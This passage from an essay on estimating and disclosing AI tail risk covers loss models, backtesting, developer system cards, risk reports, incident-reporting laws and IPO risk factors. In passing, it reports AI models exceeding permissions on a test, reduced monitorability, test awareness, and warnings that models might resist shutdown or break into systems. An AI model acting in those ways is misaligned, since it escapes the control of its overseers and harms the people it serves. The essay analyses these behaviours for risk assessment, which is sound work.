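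How events are counted affects the tail. Suppose the agent invents a discount code for one customer, and 5,000 people use it to save $400 each. The retailer records one loss of $2 million. If it counted each use separately, it would record 5,000 losses of $400, and the worst event in its history would not appear in the tail.

Readers need the exposure to convert the failure rate into an expected number of failures per year, and the usage distribution to tell when that rate no longer applies. If failures happen mainly in conversations about refunds, a surge of refund requests after Christmas would raise the rate.

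The upper bound is 10.5 divided by 500,000, the formula for five observed failures. It covers only chance in which conversations the auditors drew.

Five failures are far too few to fit a severity model, so the retailer used 2,000 past payment errors by human staff and earlier versions of the agent. Only 20 of them cost more than $10,000, so the interval for the tail index is wide. Across that interval, the expected frequency of a loss above $1 million would range from once in 13 years to once in 5,700 years, before adding the scenario.

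With a tail index of 1.5, one failure in 100,000 costs more than $1 million. At 365 failures a year, that is 0.00365 such losses annually. The scenario adds 0.002, for a total of 0.00565, or about one loss every 180 years. With the lognormal, the annual rate is 0.0006 without the scenario and 0.0026 with it, and the higher rate is about one loss every 380 years. Adding the scenario may count some losses twice, because the fitted tail already extends to losses of that size, but leaving it out would mean assuming that past errors cover every kind of mistake.

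If the true failure rate is at its upper bound, the power-law result becomes one in 100 years, which still breaches the limit, and the lognormal result becomes one in 310 years, which still meets it. Auditing more conversations would therefore not settle whether the agent complies. The retailer could instead cap the total cost of any one code at $250,000. If the cap worked 99 times in 100, whatever the cause of the loss, the power-law result would improve to about one in 18,000 years.

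Some conditions for revision are meant to catch a wrong estimate. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the next audit would find ten or more failures only about 3% of the time. Under both models, a loss above $100,000 would occur about once a decade, so one in the first year would be only weak evidence that the estimate is wrong, but it would be a good reason to recheck it.

The page covers only money. Leaked personal data and dangerous product advice would each need a separate page, because people disagree about how to put a dollar value on them.

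### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks often summarise a loss distribution with a quantile called value at risk. The retailer's 99% value at risk is $10,000 per failure, because 1 failure in 100 costs more than that. Banks normally calculate value at risk for the total loss over one or more days, so the figure means little unless the report states whether it covers a single failure or a period of time.

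Value at risk does not depend on how bad the worst 1% of losses are. Expected shortfall is their average. For a power law with tail index α, the losses above a value at risk of v follow a power law that starts at v:

P(loss > x, given loss > v) = (v / x)^α

The average of those losses is v plus the average amount by which they exceed v, which is v / (α − 1). So

expected shortfall = v + v / (α − 1) = v × α / (α − 1)

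Expected shortfall is 1.5 times value at risk if α is 3, and three times value at risk, or $30,000 for the retailer, if α is 1.5. The ratio grows without limit as α falls towards 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, so expected shortfall is undefined. The retailer's interval for α runs from 0.84 to 2.16, so its expected shortfall could be as low as $18,600 or could be undefined.

Adding up the values at risk of a company's products can also understate their combined risk. Suppose each of two agents has a 0.6% chance of causing a $10 million loss in a year and otherwise causes no loss. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.2%, so their combined 99% value at risk is $10 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this fault. At the same 99% level, it is $6 million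 for each agent, and the sum of $12 million exceeds the pair's expected shortfall of about $10 million.

Even so, expected shortfall would hardly help the retailer choose between its two models. The lognormal gives $26,000, close to the power law's $30,000. The models differ much further out, which an exceedance curve shows. It plots how often losses exceed each size, and a few points from it fit in a table (these leave out the scenario):

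| Loss above | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.7 times a year | 3.7 times a year |
| $100,000 | Once in 9 years | Once in 11 years |
| $1 million | Once in 270 years | Once in 1,700 years |
| $10 million | Once in 8,700 years | Once in 900,000 years |

The curve is better when plausible models disagree beyond the chosen quantile, and it still works when the tail index may be 1 or less. It also suits readers who care about different sizes of loss. The retailer's accountants need the first row, while an insurer that pays only for losses above $1 million needs the last two. A single number is more convenient for ranking a hundred products or setting reserves, and expected shortfall is usually the better choice for that if it is finite.

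### Backtesting

Banks check their value at risk by backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. Under rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, introduced in 1996, each day a bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, it should exceed the forecast 2.5 times on average. A bank that exceeds it up to four times faces no penalty. At five times, the multiplier used to set the bank's required capital can rise, and at ten it rises by a third.

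The test is useful but can misjudge a model. A bank with a correct model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions, and one whose losses exceed the forecast on 3% of days still has a 13% chance of four or fewer. Expected shortfall is harder to check because the test has to compare the sizes of a few extreme losses instead of counting them. When the Basel Committee later switched to expected shortfall for setting capital, it kept value at risk for backtesting.

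Now suppose the retailer claims that it will lose more than $10 million only once in a thousand years. If the claim is true, the chance of a decade without such a loss is 99%. If the real frequency is once in a hundred years, the chance is still 90%. Ten years without such a loss therefore barely favour the claim over a frequency ten times higher. The retailer would need about 3,000 loss-free years to support its claim at 95% confidence.

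A regulator could check many such claims together. If a thousand companies each claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss per year, they should have about one loss a year in total, and four or more in fewer than 2% of years. This tests only the average claim, so an individual company's claim could still be wrong. The test also fails if the companies rely on the same AI model, because a single fault could then cause four losses at once.

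The retailer can backtest the part of its curve that covers common events, such as the number of failures in each audit and the three or four losses a year above $10,000. OpenAI's simulated deployments produced forecasts of everyday misbehaviour that can be checked in the same way. Accurate forecasts of common events would not validate the rows for $1 million and above.

Vague forecasts are even worse. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that trends suggest "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now" of a major AI-assisted event. He may be right, but if 2027 passed without such an event, that would not contradict his forecast.

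### What AI developers publish

Developers publish long documents about the safety of their most capable models, and these include numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

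That is a clear improvement on the test, but 0% in 50 attempts, for example, would still leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the true rate. The yearly risk would also depend on how often real users give Astra tasks like these.

OpenAI also ran a simulated deployment on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Astra set off roughly half as many warnings of serious misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intend) as GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio alone doesn't show the absolute rate, which could have fallen from 2% to 1% or from two in a million to one in a million. Any behaviour that never appeared in the 54,000 tasks could still occur about once in 18,000 tasks.

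In the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes its misbehaviour harder to detect. This also makes the two models' warning counts harder to compare. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would produce half as many warnings even if both models misbehaved equally often. The card also discusses how evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits its results. OpenAI has responded by extending its misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, which could in time provide counts of misbehaviour in real use that tests cannot.

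OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. This comparison can help a customer choose between the two models, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the new model meets a fixed risk limit, because a safer model may still exceed that limit.

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses capability thresholds, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. DeepMind calls them critical capability levels and reports whether a model has reached them.

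Anthropic's risk reports are closest in form to the retailer's page, because they make an argument about the total risk and end in a rating. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that a deployed model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic published the first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That report weighs several kinds of catastrophic risk against the company's safeguards.

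The August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as "low", but with less confidence than before, according to the investment platform Webull. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. Publishing a loss of confidence is unusual for a company, and useful. But an outsider can't tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

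Verbal ratings are especially hard to interpret when several are multiplied together, because differences in how readers understand them compound. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out one of Anthropic's arguments as a sum of several risks. Each risk is the product of three terms, most of them rated in words from "high" to "very low". Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10 and "very low" to mean 1 in 100, while another takes them to mean 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If a risk has two "low" terms and one "very low" term, the first reader gets 1 in 10,000 and the second gets 1 in 100 million.

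Many safety claims rest on benchmarks that supply little of the information a tail-risk report should state. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they usually report a single figure without a confidence interval. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. Of the 36 that grade severity, 14 justify their grades, for example by citing an industry standard. 170 of the benchmarks test only for known problems with prepared prompts, so a developer who relies on them has little evidence about failures nobody has anticipated.

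### Legal duties to report

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a page like the retailer's. Developers who sign it must give the AI Office a model report that describes their risk analysis, their safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary, and developers choose how much of the risk analysis to quantify.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for incident reports.

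As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring the reporting of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

Incident reports, like the public databases, give the number of failures but not the exposure. The public also will not see all of the reports. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities have no general duty to publish the reports.

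The design of a reporting system also affects how many incidents companies report. Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. In aviation, the FAA has NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, so airline staff can report near misses with less fear. These reports matter for tail risk because near misses are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for learning and punishment.

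### Risk factors in company filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their material risks, and they can face liability if they mislead investors. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harms that AI systems later cause.

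Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed the incident's type of risk before it happened or in its next report. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

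Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search software cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

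Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the company's disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the study matched incidents to disclosures generously, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies rewrote their warnings with details of what had happened in response to only 1% of the incidents. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

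Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public share sale, a document for investors, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX devoted 38 pages to risk factors (KSAT, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

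Anthropic warns that its models might resist shutdown or break into other companies' systems, and that AI might advance too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard new models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and tells investors it can't guarantee those calls are right. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes an earlier draft of the S-1, in which Anthropic conceded that models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" on assessing their safety.

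These warnings name many of the right events but give no frequencies or ranges of loss. An investor can't tell from them whether extinction is more or less likely than a shortage of chips. The length of the list may also make it harder to see which risks matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks the company plays down the danger.

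National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes one passage that bears on how large the losses could be, a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could make this warning more informative by naming a few scenarios and giving a range of losses for each, as American insurers already do for terrorism.

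### Objections to publishing probabilities

Publication could help attackers. A thief could do little with the retailer's failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but a lot with the wording that makes the agent hand out a code. A failure rate alone can also be dangerous. An attacker who learns that a safeguard against weapons advice fails once in 50 tries has reason to keep trying.

The usual way to handle sensitive information is staged disclosure, in which the public gets the estimates and limits, while regulators and reviewers also get the details. Navaie proposes four formal levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too hazardous to release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allows the company to redact sensitive details from its published Risk Reports. The disadvantage of staged disclosure is that the developer usually decides what counts as sensitive.

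Liability is a stronger reason for silence. If the retailer publishes an estimate of "once in 180 years" when its limit is once in 200, keeps the agent running and then loses $3 million, its shareholders can show that it knew the risk exceeded its limit. A lawyer would prefer "we may suffer material losses", which no outcome can contradict. Vague language carries some risk too, since a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Legislators could protect companies that follow a prescribed method honestly, much as aviation's voluntary reporting system offers some protection to people who report their own mistakes.

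Numbers may also give false assurance, though verbal claims can too, and their errors are harder to find. If the retailer published only its lognormal result of once in 380 years, readers would conclude that it met the limit comfortably. Publishing both models and the interval for the tail index would correct that, although some readers would call the resulting range too wide to be useful. But the range accurately describes what the retailer knows, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent should know it too.

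The incentive to choose a favourable model is the hardest problem. The retailer's staff could justify the lognormal model to any auditor, and using it would let them avoid an expensive cap on discount codes. They could also redefine the event or audit conversations in a quiet month, and none of these choices would require them to lie.

A regulator could limit that freedom by requiring every company to report a power-law result beside its preferred one, fixing the threshold for fitting the tail, and making companies register their method before they see the data. Bank regulators have had to do something similar, because banks that used their own models arrived at low capital requirements, which benefited them. Once the latest Basel rules apply in full, a bank's own models cannot lower its total requirement below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard methods. An error in a standard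 method affects every company at once, so companies should still publish their own analysis alongside it.

Independent reviewers can catch problems that a rule does not anticipate. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument and the interpretation of test results. These findings do not show that the risk was high, but they are the strongest evidence so far that outside review of these reports can be more than a formality.

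Such review is still rare. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. External review is an aim in Anthropic's policy. According to Anthropic's record of changes, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has had the power since April 2026 to request reviews and approve the reviewers. This is better than letting management choose its own reviewers, although a regulator would be more independent.

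Compulsory disclosure could also turn into boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cyber security warnings used to be a fair sign of later breaches. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became a weaker sign of breaches. A rate with a sample size and a date is harder to copy from a competitor, because an auditor could later prove the figures wrong.

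Some evidence suggests that companies change what they do when figures about their failures are published. Allmendinger and colleagues cite American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite AI companies that reduced differences in their systems' accuracy across groups of people after an independent audit published those differences. The failures in both cases were common enough to count. Even sceptical readers can find Anthropic's disclosures about rarer risks worthwhile. Mowshowitz initially doubted the company's Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the 186-page August edition with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

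A developer could fill in most of the retailer's entries for a catastrophe that has never happened, without claiming the retailer's precision. It could give the probability as a range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, name the scenarios behind the estimate and publish the limit it applies. If that limit were 1 in 1,000, it would fall inside the range, and the developer would have to explain why it was releasing the model even though the risk might exceed the limit.
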